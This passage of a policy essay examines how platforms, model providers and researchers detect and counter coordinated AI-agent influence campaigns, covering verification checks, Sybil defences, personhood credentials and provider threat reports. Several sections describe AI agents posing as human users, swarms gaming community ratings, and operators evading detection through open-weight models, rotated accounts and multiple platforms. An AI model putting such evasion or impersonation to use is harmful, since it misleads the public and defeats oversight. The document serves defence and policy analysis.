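| Reduced reach | 1 | 50% | That views have fallen, after a delay | A notice, and a review within days |
| Public label | 3 | 75% | That the platform suspects this account or post | A fast correction that the same readers will see |
| Request for verification | 4 | 80% | That the platform suspects this account, but not why | A choice of methods, and help for people who can't use any of them |
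| Suspension | 20 | 95% | Which members failed, so survivors can compare themselves with them | A reason, a human reviewer, and the return of posts and followers |

The order is not fixed. A fingerprint check that takes a few seconds might harm an ordinary user by only 0.1, which gives a threshold of 9%, while a demand for a passport could rank close to suspension.

These thresholds compare each response with doing nothing. A platform with several options should choose the one with the lowest expected harm, which makes suspension harder to justify. Suppose reduced reach prevents 80% of the harm a member would do and does 0.8 units of harm to an ordinary user. Suspension would prevent the other 20%, but it would do 19.2 more units of harm to an ordinary user. It is better than reduced reach only when *p* exceeds 19.2 / 19.4, or about 99%.

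A platform also has to consider what a coalition can learn from its response, since the simulated coalitions changed their behaviour after labels and bans. Suspending accounts in batches makes it harder for a coalition to work out which action exposed it. But *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* (Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst) criticises platforms for doing this, because a campaign has often gone viral before the platform removes the accounts. A reasonable compromise is to reduce the accounts' reach immediately and suspend them later in a batch.

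If a platform secretly reduces an account's reach, innocent users can't appeal because they don't know about the restriction. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, and to have a process for dealing with false positives. The platform can tell the user that it suspects coordination, how long the restriction lasts and how to contest it, without naming the signal behind the flag. A coalition gains little from this, since it would notice the fall in views anyway. But users can't rebut evidence they haven't seen, so the reviewer has to look for innocent explanations, such as a fan club or a shared office.

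### Asking for proof that a person is present

Reddit and X both introduced verification requests for suspicious accounts in 2026. Reddit announced its policy on 25 March, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Reddit labels openly automated accounts "[App]", continues to remove harmful bots, and requires accounts that show signs of automation, such as posting unusually fast, to verify that a human runs them. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, these requests should be rare, and Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. The checks include Face ID and passkeys (login keys that users unlock on their own devices).

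X's liveness check asks flagged accounts for a selfie video, Face ID or Touch ID, and users will soon be able to wave a hand at the camera instead (Hutchinson, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, October 2026). The hand wave looks weak. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues had already warned in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that AI could increasingly imitate a person following instructions on a live video call.

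Even a reliable check for a human shows only that a person was present at that moment. Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood* reports Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, as saying that passkeys get a platform "pretty far" because "a human has to touch or do or look at something". That is reasonable for a simple bot with nobody behind it, but one person may pass the check for many accounts, and an agent can resume control afterwards.

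Failing a check may also be too little evidence to justify suspending an account. Suppose an account has a 50% chance of belonging to a coalition. Suppose also that 80% of coalition accounts fail the check, while 10% of ordinary users fail because they ignore the message or have an old phone. A failure then raises the probability to 89%, still below the 95% needed for suspension, and a pass lowers it to 18%. Restricting an account that fails, as Reddit may do, is therefore easier to defend than suspending it.

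### Sybil attacks

All these responses require the platform to pick out suspicious accounts. Other defences try to limit what a coalition can gain even if nobody recognises it. They address the Sybil attack, in which one party gains influence by controlling many identities that appear independent.

Suppose 200 honest people vote in an online poll, 150 against a proposal and 50 for it. An operator can reverse the result with 101 extra accounts, which would cost about $10 at ten cents each. Any system that counts likes, reviews or complaints can be manipulated in the same way, so when accounts are cheap, the totals mostly depend on who bought accounts.

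Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), introduced the term while studying networks of computers that protect files by storing copies on several machines. The copies are no protection if one machine is posing as all the others. Without a trusted authority, members of the network can either test newcomers themselves or let existing members vouch for them. Douceur proved that both approaches fail:

- If newcomers have to solve a hard computing puzzle, an attacker with 500 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 500 members.
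- Unless all newcomers take the test at the same moment, the attacker can reuse one machine for any number of identities in turn.
- If five existing members have to vouch for a newcomer, an attacker with five accepted identities can vouch for as many more as it likes.
- If honest members run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can show a different identity to each group of five. Among 1,000 honest members, it can get 200 identities accepted.

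Douceur concluded that only a central authority can prevent Sybil attacks under realistic conditions. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* agrees that trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate them, but notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one identity. In practice, someone has to check this by hand or in person.

A social network has a central authority, the platform, but it registers accounts without knowing how many people are behind them. Many platforms therefore rely on something they expect to be scarce, such as phone numbers. Douceur warned that security that depends on another system can disappear when that system changes. This has happened with phone numbers, because people can now get virtual ones. Adler and colleagues consider phone numbers, like email addresses, too plentiful to show that two users are different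 people.

### Making extra accounts count for less

Some defences, including SybilGuard and SybilRank, use friendships between accounts. A coalition can create any number of links among its own accounts, but it has to persuade real people to link to them. The method starts from accounts the platform trusts and takes short random walks through the network, moving to a random friend at each step. Accounts that the walks rarely reach get a low rank.

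Suppose a network has a million ordinary accounts with 100 friends each. A coalition adds 1,000 accounts, each with one real friend and 99 links to other members. After walks of 20 steps, a coalition account gets less than a fifth as many visits as an ordinary one. If the coalition grows to 10,000 accounts but still has only 1,000 real friends in total, each account gets about a fiftieth as many visits as an ordinary one. But if each of the original 1,000 accounts has 20 real friends and 80 links to other members, the walks can't be used to distinguish them from ordinary accounts.

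Such methods therefore assume that automated accounts struggle to connect with real users. This was a reasonable assumption for crude bots, but fox8 gained real followers, and an AI agent can chat with thousands of people. The methods also assume that honest users form one well-connected network. A small language community or a group of newcomers may have few links to the rest of the platform, and will then look like a coalition.

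A platform can also give less weight to voices that aren't independent. Statisticians have a simple formula for how many independent observations a set of correlated ones is worth:

effective voices = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the number of accounts and *r* the average correlation between their choices. If *r* is 0.05, 400 accounts count as 19 voices and 4,000 accounts count as just under 20. The coalition can't get past 20 however many accounts it adds, unless it also makes their choices less alike.

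The main advantage of giving correlated accounts less combined weight is that the platform doesn't have to decide whether a group is malicious. Fan clubs and sincere movements will lose some influence, but nobody will lose an account. The platform should measure the correlation on past choices, because otherwise it will treat everyone who complains about the same broken kettle as one person. Newcomers have no past choices to measure, so the platform must choose between giving them little weight, which reduces the influence of honest newcomers, and giving them more, which increases the influence of new coalitions.

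X's Community Notes takes a related approach, favouring notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. Schroeder and colleagues warn that a swarm could place its message in opposing communities to make them appear to agree. Counting independent voices has the same weakness if agents build up different histories before they act together.

Raising the price of an account is simpler. Schroeder and colleagues suggest symbolic subscription fees. Adler and colleagues object that fees are hardest on people with low incomes and don't stop the more profitable kinds of abuse. Both objections are right, but how serious they are depends on the form of the fee. If an account costs a single payment of $5, somebody who keeps it for five years pays about eight cents a month, while a coalition that loses each account after two weeks pays about $10 a month for every account it keeps running. Faster detection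 would raise the coalition's costs further without affecting the ordinary user, though these costs would hurt a review-fraud business much more than a government.

### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is a digital proof that an account holder is a real and distinct person, without revealing who. Adler and colleagues set two requirements. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and nobody can link the holder's activity across services, even if the issuer and the services cooperate. A typical system would work like this:

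1. An issuer, such as a government, checks that the applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential from it. The check includes something AI can't do online, such as appearing in person or having a passport.
2. The person stores the credential on a phone.
3. When a website asks, the phone supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The website learns only that the visitor holds a valid credential.
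4. The phone also gives the website a pseudonym, which is always the same on that site and different everywhere else. The site can refuse a second account or keep out somebody it has banned, but it can't match its users with those of another site.
5. The credential expires or the holder has to confirm it from time to time, which limits the damage if somebody steals it.

Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, so that none has too much power, but this loosens the limit on accounts. With five issuers and one account per credential, a person could have five accounts. A coalition of 400 accounts would then need at least 80 people, which is far harder to arrange than 400 email addresses.

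Credentials can also make a wrongful suspension more harmful. A person who wrongly loses an account today can open another, but a ban linked to a credential may shut them out for good. If this makes a wrongful suspension 100 times as bad as missing a group member, the threshold for suspending an account rises from 95% to 99%.

The largest system of this kind is World ID, from a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. It verifies people by scanning their irises with a device called the Orb. According to Fortune (2026), nearly 18 million people, well under 1% of internet users, have verified themselves, compared with 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes new or expanded links with Zoom, DocuSign and Tinder, but says the company has struggled to win over everyday users. Reddit is also considering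 World ID. *Personhood credentials*, some of whose authors worked at OpenAI, discloses the connection with World and endorses no particular system. British Columbia's government has issued a similar credential.

So far, the law puts more pressure on platforms to check users' ages than to check that users are human. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) notes that age-verification rules may force Reddit to use government ID in the UK, Australia and some US states, although the company would prefer not to. Biometric Update reports that Britain's data protection regulator fined Reddit £14.47 million over its age checks. The cryptography behind personhood credentials could also prove a user's age without revealing their name, so a platform might eventually use one privacy-preserving system for both checks.

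### Objections to credentials

Critics worry most about privacy. The credential itself reveals very little, but Adler and colleagues acknowledge that websites can still track people through their browsers, and that a dishonest site could use the check as a pretext to ask for a photo of a passport. Their main reply is that platforms under pressure from AI agents may otherwise demand identity documents from everyone. This is a good argument if a platform would otherwise do that, but it is weaker if the platform currently asks for no proof of identity.

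Credentials could also exclude people. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to keep one. Issuers could verify people without these documents, and platforms could require credentials only for extra features. But if a platform ranks verified accounts higher, all other accounts become less visible, so a voluntary scheme can become close to compulsory.

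Exclusion is especially serious for people who need anonymity. A dissident may not trust cryptography she can't check, and her government could refuse to give credentials to its critics. Marcus and colleagues don't want users to hand their ID to platforms, and they would require proof only for "high-reach interactions". That limit protects private conversation, but a dissident who wants to change anything needs to reach many people. A credential from a foreign or non-governmental issuer would help her more, provided she can get one safely.

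Some people will rent out their personhood credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if one credential can verify many accounts. Limiting each credential to one account per site makes renting less attractive, because lenders give up their own account, but people who don't use the site lose nothing. A coalition renting from 400 people at $10 a month each would pay $4,000 a month, which is too much for many scammers but trivial for a state. Frequent re-authentication raises the price, but it also annoys honest users. Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* describes a stricter check, which lets users have a video selfie compared with the photos on their account. This can expose a thief, but it ties the account to a face, which personhood credentials are supposed to avoid.

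Finally, many people will want an agent to act for them. Schroeder and colleagues accept that openly disclosed personal AI could help people take part in public life when they lack time or don't speak the language. Credentials suit such agents better than liveness checks do, because they can limit how many accounts each person has without banning AI. If one person's five agents all carry the same pseudonym, the platform can count them as one voice. Barrientos reports in *Sam Altman's World Is Trying to Turn Human Identity Into Internet Infrastructure* that World's AgentKit already lets verified people give agents a limited credential. Reddit has a simpler system, in which developers can register compliant automated accounts for the "[App]" label (Help Net Security, *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*). Neither system would reveal that a verified person has secretly handed an account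 to an agent.

Credentials are most justified where a platform counts people, as in polls, reviews and petitions. In ordinary conversation, they pose a greater risk to anonymous speech and their benefit is less clear, because a single persuasive account can also do harm.

### AI shields and defensive agents

Schroeder and colleagues propose two further defences. The first is an optional "AI shield" for each user. It would label posts that probably come from a swarm, give a short explanation and let the user hide them or move them down the feed. Scoring posts on the user's device would protect privacy. Users could also share anonymous feedback as a public early-warning system.

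A shield lets people set their own threshold for hiding posts. Someone who would rather miss a few real posts than see a fake one can hide every post that scores above 30%, and a mistake affects only that reader. But the shield needs evidence about groups, which the platform would have to supply because one person's feed doesn't contain it. A score that every user can see would also let a coalition test its posts before publishing them widely.

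The shared feedback is the weakest part of the shields. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could approve their own propaganda and file false reports against legitimate opponents. This is a Sybil attack on the warning system, so the platform would have to limit each person's reports or discount reports that aren't independent. Until it can do that, shields are safer as private filters.

The second proposal is to use defensive agents, openly labelled as AI, to answer a campaign with accurate information and warn the communities it targets. Schroeder and colleagues call this perhaps the most perilous countermeasure, because a government could use the agents to suppress dissent or support incumbents. They would allow it only with independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as manipulation, and clear watermarks. They also want the agents to intervene only where somebody has verified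 the manipulation, since a flood of official replies would also drown out human voices.

These conditions are sensible, but they remove much of the benefit. Verification takes time, and most people may have seen the campaign before it is complete. Defensive agents are also at a disadvantage because they can't lie or pretend to be human, and calm corrections spread less easily than outrage. Warnings between ordinary users worked well in the simulated fraud study, but people might not trust a labelled government agent as much as they trust a friend. The word "defensive" can also be used loosely, as when IntelEye applied it to its own agent-run accounts. A platform could get some of the same benefit at less risk by helping users warn each other.

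### Field evidence

Very little public evidence shows that any of these measures has reduced coordinated abuse on a real platform. PPC Land reports that Reddit's moderation models prevent 23 million spam views a day. This is Reddit's own figure, it covers all spam, and it could rise because the filters improved or because there was more spam. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) describes how X posted live updates on its campaign against chatbot spam for 24 hours in July, but a record of the company's efforts doesn't show how much abuse remained. Hutchinson mentions reports that bots on X have, if anything, become a bigger problem under Elon Musk.

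Results from a single website are no substitute for better evidence. In *Why we use CAPTCHAs*, Ullrich (2026) found that only one of about 300 requests to his site passed a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots, and concluded that 99.7% of the requests came from bots. But failing a CAPTCHA doesn't prove that a request came from a bot, and Ullrich himself noticed at least one kind of false positive. His test also covered automated traffic to web pages, not coalitions of AI agents that maintain believable accounts.

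A platform could get much better evidence from a randomised trial. It could take 200 suspicious clusters, request verification from a random half immediately and from the rest two weeks later, and compare how many ordinary users saw each cluster's messages in the meantime. The count should include messages from replacement accounts, because verification achieves little if a coalition just changes accounts. The delay would allow some abuse to continue, so the platform should leave out clusters that pose an immediate danger. Reddit and X could run such a trial now, since both already decide which accounts to check.

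## Sharing evidence among platforms, model providers and researchers

A platform's own records cover only part of what a coalition does. The company whose model writes the posts, the firm that hosts the coalition's websites and the researchers who read its output each hold other parts of the evidence.

### One network, four partial views

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, traces about 70 fake local news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The operator used a single Claude account to write articles and to rewrite real ones with a political slant. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts posed as commenters. The sites supported different political sides in different places, which is consistent with a business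 that sells influence to any paying client.

| Party | What it sees | Link it could supply in this case | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, outputs, customer details | One customer requested articles for all the sites in a fixed format | Who read the articles, and text from other models |
| Web host or domain registrar | Registrations, servers, traffic | Someone in France registered the domains within ten weeks, and all the sites ran on one shared deployment | Who wrote the text, and the accounts on X |
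| Social platform | Accounts, devices, internet addresses, views | Most of the fake accounts date from June and July 2025, and some may share devices | The prompts, and activity on the websites |
| Outside researcher | Public posts and pages | Several sites published almost identical articles within three minutes, under the names of journalists who don't exist | The private records of the other three |

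The shared hosting shows that the websites belong together, but it doesn't connect them to the 250 commenters. The creation dates of the commenters' accounts are weak evidence, since many ordinary people also joined X that summer. Anthropic could connect the sites, the articles and the X accounts because it had the customer's prompts and could compare them with public pages.

None of the four parties would necessarily know who paid for the articles. Anthropic suspects that one or more clients had a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but could not confirm it. Most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts in the first weeks had ties to Congo, but only 318 articles, under 4% of the total, were about the country. An insider could settle such a question. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), for example, relies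 on leaked internal documents for its account of GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seems to use generative AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

Combining evidence from several parties can justify action that none of them could justify alone. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a coalition, and X observes a signal on an account that is 50 times as likely for a member as for an ordinary account. That raises the probability that the account is a member to only about 5%. If a model provider adds a signal of the same strength, the probability rises to 71%. A web host's signal that is 20 times as likely for a member would then raise it to 98%, which is enough for a suspension under the costs assumed earlier.

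This works only if the signals are independent. If the provider investigated an account just because X had flagged it, and then reported it as suspicious partly because of that flag, X would be counting its own evidence twice. Each shared report should therefore state what prompted it.

### What open models and several platforms take away

The LKM network was fairly easy to connect because one customer account supplied all the sites. If the agency had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no provider would have had the prompts, but investigators could still have used the hosting records, the timing of the articles and X's data. If it had also hosted each site separately, they would have had to rely mainly on X's data and on similarities in text and timing, which a coalition can reduce by rewording its posts and spreading them out over time.

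Some operators already run their agents on openly downloadable models, according to the officials who described Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns to the New York Times. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that China's strategy of "cyber special operations" emphasises running open-weight models on local machines.

An operator can also use several commercial providers, so that each sees only part of the operation. One person in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts and probably used another company's model to make the pictures. Anthropic found a campaign in Kenya only after OpenAI passed on a tip that a banned user had returned to its service.

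Spreading accounts over several platforms hides links between them. A coalition of 300 accounts contains 44,850 pairs. If it puts 100 accounts on each of three platforms, only 14,850 of those pairs have both accounts on the same platform. No single platform can compare the accounts in the other two thirds of the pairs.

### What the companies have disclosed

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays in one community on one platform, to Category Six. Anthropic's September report covers nine such operations. OpenAI's June report describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign around a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute.

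| Operation | What exposed it or tied it together | What was automated | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | A tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner | Writing, from a person's talking points | Four |
| About 1,000 fake X accounts aimed at Malaysia | Anthropic's internal detection | Account upkeep, inflated views, rewriting of news | Two |
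| Propaganda planning for three Iranian state bodies | Users named their institutions and roles in their prompts | Drafting of manuals, plans and posts | Three |
| Fake party-political news in Bangladesh | An internal investigation | Fixed batches of stories, and a schedule for uploading videos | Three |
| Campaign linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK | The same instructions in every workspace | Live conversations by a shared agent, under human review | Two |
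| Posts praising a Kenyan minister | A tip from OpenAI | Variations on a message, 50 at a time | One |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | An instruction file that named the intended recipients | Reports and profiles, from one file reused in hundreds of sessions | Three |
| Chinese criticism of US technology policy and tariffs | Police terminology in prompts, and X accounts that reposted each other | Comments and cartoons | One |
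| The International Burke Institute | AI-written posts that promoted its website | Promotional posts and replies only | Low Three |

None of these cases shows agents dividing a campaign among themselves without a leader. Most belong on the first two levels of the scale from AI-assisted writing to swarms. The Bangladeshi operation needed little supervision, but it followed a fixed script and did not adapt.

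The MEK-linked campaign is the most relevant to leaderless coalitions. Its operators did not share account infrastructure and showed no signs of coordination. They used a common AI agent whose memory files held instructions, approved sources and lists of banned words, so the agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. Anthropic observes that people who work from such a central setup don't need to coordinate or even know each other. A social platform might therefore see no contact between their accounts, while the model provider sees the same instructions behind all of them. However, a committee approved the content, and Anthropic thinks the campaign was probably centrally directed.

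Platforms' own reports, by contrast, can show how many accounts and followers a network had, but not how its operators produced the posts. Meta's figures for the Iranian network it removed in August are an example.

These disclosures are not a representative sample. Anthropic calls its cases the most notable and novel, and people who run open models on their own machines can't appear in a provider's report. The reports also overrepresent careless operators, who are easier to detect, as fox8 was. The Iranian users hid their location but told Claude where they worked, and members of one Chinese group uploaded work reports that described their aims.

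The low reach of most of these operations is only moderately reassuring, because Anthropic cannot follow an operation once it goes live and has to search for published material from outside. In the Bangladeshi case, it could not identify all the channels that had used the output. The LKM network, however, had time to find an audience and apparently failed. Its near-identical articles appeared in September 2025, at least eleven weeks before Anthropic stopped it, since the report covers operations stopped from December onwards.

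Providers can also have a stake in what they report. One of the Chinese groups criticised the building of AI data centres, and accounts connected to the other spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI has an obvious interest in presenting both as foreign manipulation. Its evidence may well be sound, but outsiders can't inspect the prompts. X's suspension of some of these accounts supports OpenAI's findings because, according to OpenAI, X acted independently.

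A model provider can see only a small part of a campaign, even in a well-documented case. The Burke Institute's articles did not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Investigators found the rest of the campaign through the AI-written posts, which were a small part of it.

### An observatory for influence operations

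Companies and researchers currently share evidence through tips and published lists of domains and accounts, but outsiders have no right to demand it. The people who found the messages on the German wiki, for instance, had to wait for OpenAI to confirm that its agents had written them.

In *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory, a permanent network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international institutions. It would agree on standards of evidence, collect narrowly defined data in ways that protect privacy, and let approved researchers analyse the data in a secure environment. Journalists, civil-society groups and whistleblowers would also contribute. For serious cross-border incidents, an impartial international body would investigate and publish verified reports. National regulators could use these reports to support penalties, but the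 observatory itself would not impose any.

In the LKM case, an observatory could have asked X whether the commenters shared devices and asked the host which customer paid for the servers. It could also have told other model providers what to look for. The proposal doesn't explain why a company would answer. Companies would probably need a legal duty to take part, or at least a promise that they won't be penalised for reporting misuse of their own products.

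Privacy is a serious problem because providers' logs contain private conversations, and platforms' logs contain locations and contacts. Sharing only technical traces, such as a domain name or the identifier of a shared deployment, exposes much less. Replacing personal details with scrambled codes, or hashes, gives limited protection because a computer can, for example, hash every possible phone number and look for matches. Private set intersection is better, since it lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the others. However, it relies on exact matches, so it works for identifiers but misses reworded posts.

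Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one platform wrongly lists a fan club as a group of AI agents and four others copy the entry, members could lose their accounts on all five. The five platforms would also seem to agree, although four only copied the first. Each entry should name its original source and expire, and corrections should go to everyone who received it. Schroeder and colleagues warn that false accusations of being a bot could become a way to discredit people, and a shared list would make such accusations more powerful. They also think some operators may welcome having their agents exposed, because it makes people doubt everyone else.

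### Mandatory detection and commercial penalties

The same *Science* article recommends that platforms continuously scan live traffic for unlikely coordination and submit to public audits. The detectors would look for coordination rather than assess whether posts are true, so no authority would have to rule on political claims. This avoids one kind of censorship, but sincere movements also coordinate, and an official could still choose which ones to investigate.

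The argument for compelling platforms is that they have poor incentives. Fake accounts raise the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and users often can't tell that an account is fake, so they don't leave. Schroeder and colleagues suggest enforcing the rules financially, for example by cutting off platforms that don't comply from advertising markets or app stores. Platforms could also stop paying for content that malicious swarms spread, discount artificial engagement in their rankings and publish audited figures on bot traffic. Menczer, writing in Salon, likewise wants to restrict what people can earn from fake engagement.

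A badly designed penalty would encourage platforms to suspend innocent people. In the earlier example, where a wrongful suspension was 20 times as bad as a missed member, the threshold for suspension was 95%. If a regulator's fines make each missed member ten times as bad for the platform, the threshold falls to 20/30, or 67%. Audits should therefore penalise wrongful suspensions as well as missed members, and test the detector on campaigns whose members the auditor knows.

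Removal from app stores is a particularly blunt penalty because it affects every user. It would also give Apple and Google a great deal of power over other companies, and Google itself runs a large video platform. Reducing advertising revenue in steps would be easier to adjust and reverse.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that governments, like markets, can fail. An administration could enforce a detection mandate only against platforms it dislikes, or write rules that small decentralised networks can't meet. Politicians may also be reluctant to restrict tools that help their own campaigns. The proposed safeguards explicitly cover parties, candidates and officeholders, which is sensible but will make the rules harder to pass.

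### Access for outside researchers

Audits are more credible if outsiders can study the company's data. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to study data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Qualifying researchers can use publicly accessible data, in real time where technically possible. Vetted researchers can also apply through a national regulator for data that the public can't see. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data.

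The rules for non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025. They matter for work on coalitions because outsiders have never been able to test evidence such as device records and viewing histories. However, a platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets, provided it suggests an alternative. Platforms could easily raise this objection to requests for the signals their detectors use.

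Even access to public data has been difficult to enforce. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get this data. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including its failure to give researchers access to public data.

In the United States, monitoring has declined. The FBI disbanded its Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation that April. Menczer wrote in February 2026 that the government had also defunded research and that researchers no longer had the platform data they needed. The last point is too broad if it includes Europe, but academics have lost the free access to X that his team had when it found fox8. The Cipher Brief's *The Last Undefended Perimeter* describes the federal institutions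 that tracked influence operations as in transition, with no replacement yet in place.

As independent monitoring shrinks, the public has to rely more on the companies' own reports, with all their gaps.

### Mali, Ethiopia and governments that run accounts

Most proposals for sharing evidence assume that governments are on the defenders' side. In an October study, Schroeder and colleagues describe Mali and Ethiopia as places where this may be false. Their study is a risk analysis based on earlier research, and they do not claim to have found an AI swarm in either country.

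AI models perform worse in many African languages than in English, so agents may make mistakes that give them away. But detectors and fact-checking tools also perform worse in these languages, and may miss a coordinated message in local slang or flag ordinary speech. *TeleTwin*'s success across Russian and English is therefore little evidence that it would work in Amharic or Tigrinya. Operators can also hire local people to correct the text or switch to French or English, and defenders have to monitor whichever language they use. Schroeder and colleagues recommend testing detectors separately for each language and dialect, with speakers who understand its idioms and coded expressions.

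In Mali, several armed and political groups compete online, and few institutions can check their claims. In one survey, about 68% of journalists and media professionals reported self-censorship or concerns about censorship. Citizens supply missing coverage from conflict zones, often based on unconfirmed accounts. Sincere reporting is already hard to distinguish from organised influence. Malians abroad also post a lot about the country, so a foreign internet address is poor evidence of foreign interference.

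In Ethiopia, researchers have documented a government "media army", paid activists and influencers, and coordinated messages that supporters at home and abroad repeat. Many of these people are real and some are sincere, so neither a bot detector nor proof of personhood would exclude them. AI could make their work cheaper without replacing them. The government has also adopted the language of fact-checking in its own communication, so a "verified" label on a post may be part of the campaign.

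Giving evidence to such a government could be dangerous. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that a consultant for Mali's security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects mobile operators' data and compiles dossiers on people. Shared archives are also risky. In Egypt, opponents of the regime used accounts without personal details and deleted their calls to protest to protect themselves. A detector could easily treat both habits as suspicious, and an archive would preserve the deleted posts.

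Removing a government's accounts may also harm other users. During Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended accounts linked to the government for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and the authorities then blocked Facebook. A block like this can leave voters with less information even if the platform was right about every account. But if a platform gives in to the threat of a block, any government willing to make that threat can run fake accounts without losing them. Publishing the evidence would at least let journalists report the campaign through other channels.

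Those other means matter because only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio is still the most widely used source of news in the countries surveyed. False stories can spread from a small online public to radio and conversation, losing the clues to their origin. Of the operations that Anthropic rated, the one in the Central African Republic reached the highest category through a daily FM broadcast, which a coordination detector would not have checked.

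Schroeder and colleagues suggest that regional organisations such as the African Union, the West African bloc ECOWAS and its East African counterpart IGAD monitor AI-driven influence together. These bodies already cooperate on election observation, but Mali left ECOWAS in January 2025. IGAD's members include Ethiopia and Uganda, and a monitoring network would need the power to publish findings about its own member states. Until one has that power, it may be safer to share evidence through independent groups. All Eyes on Wagner, for example, gave its information about the Central African operation directly to Anthropic, which confirmed it and removed the account.
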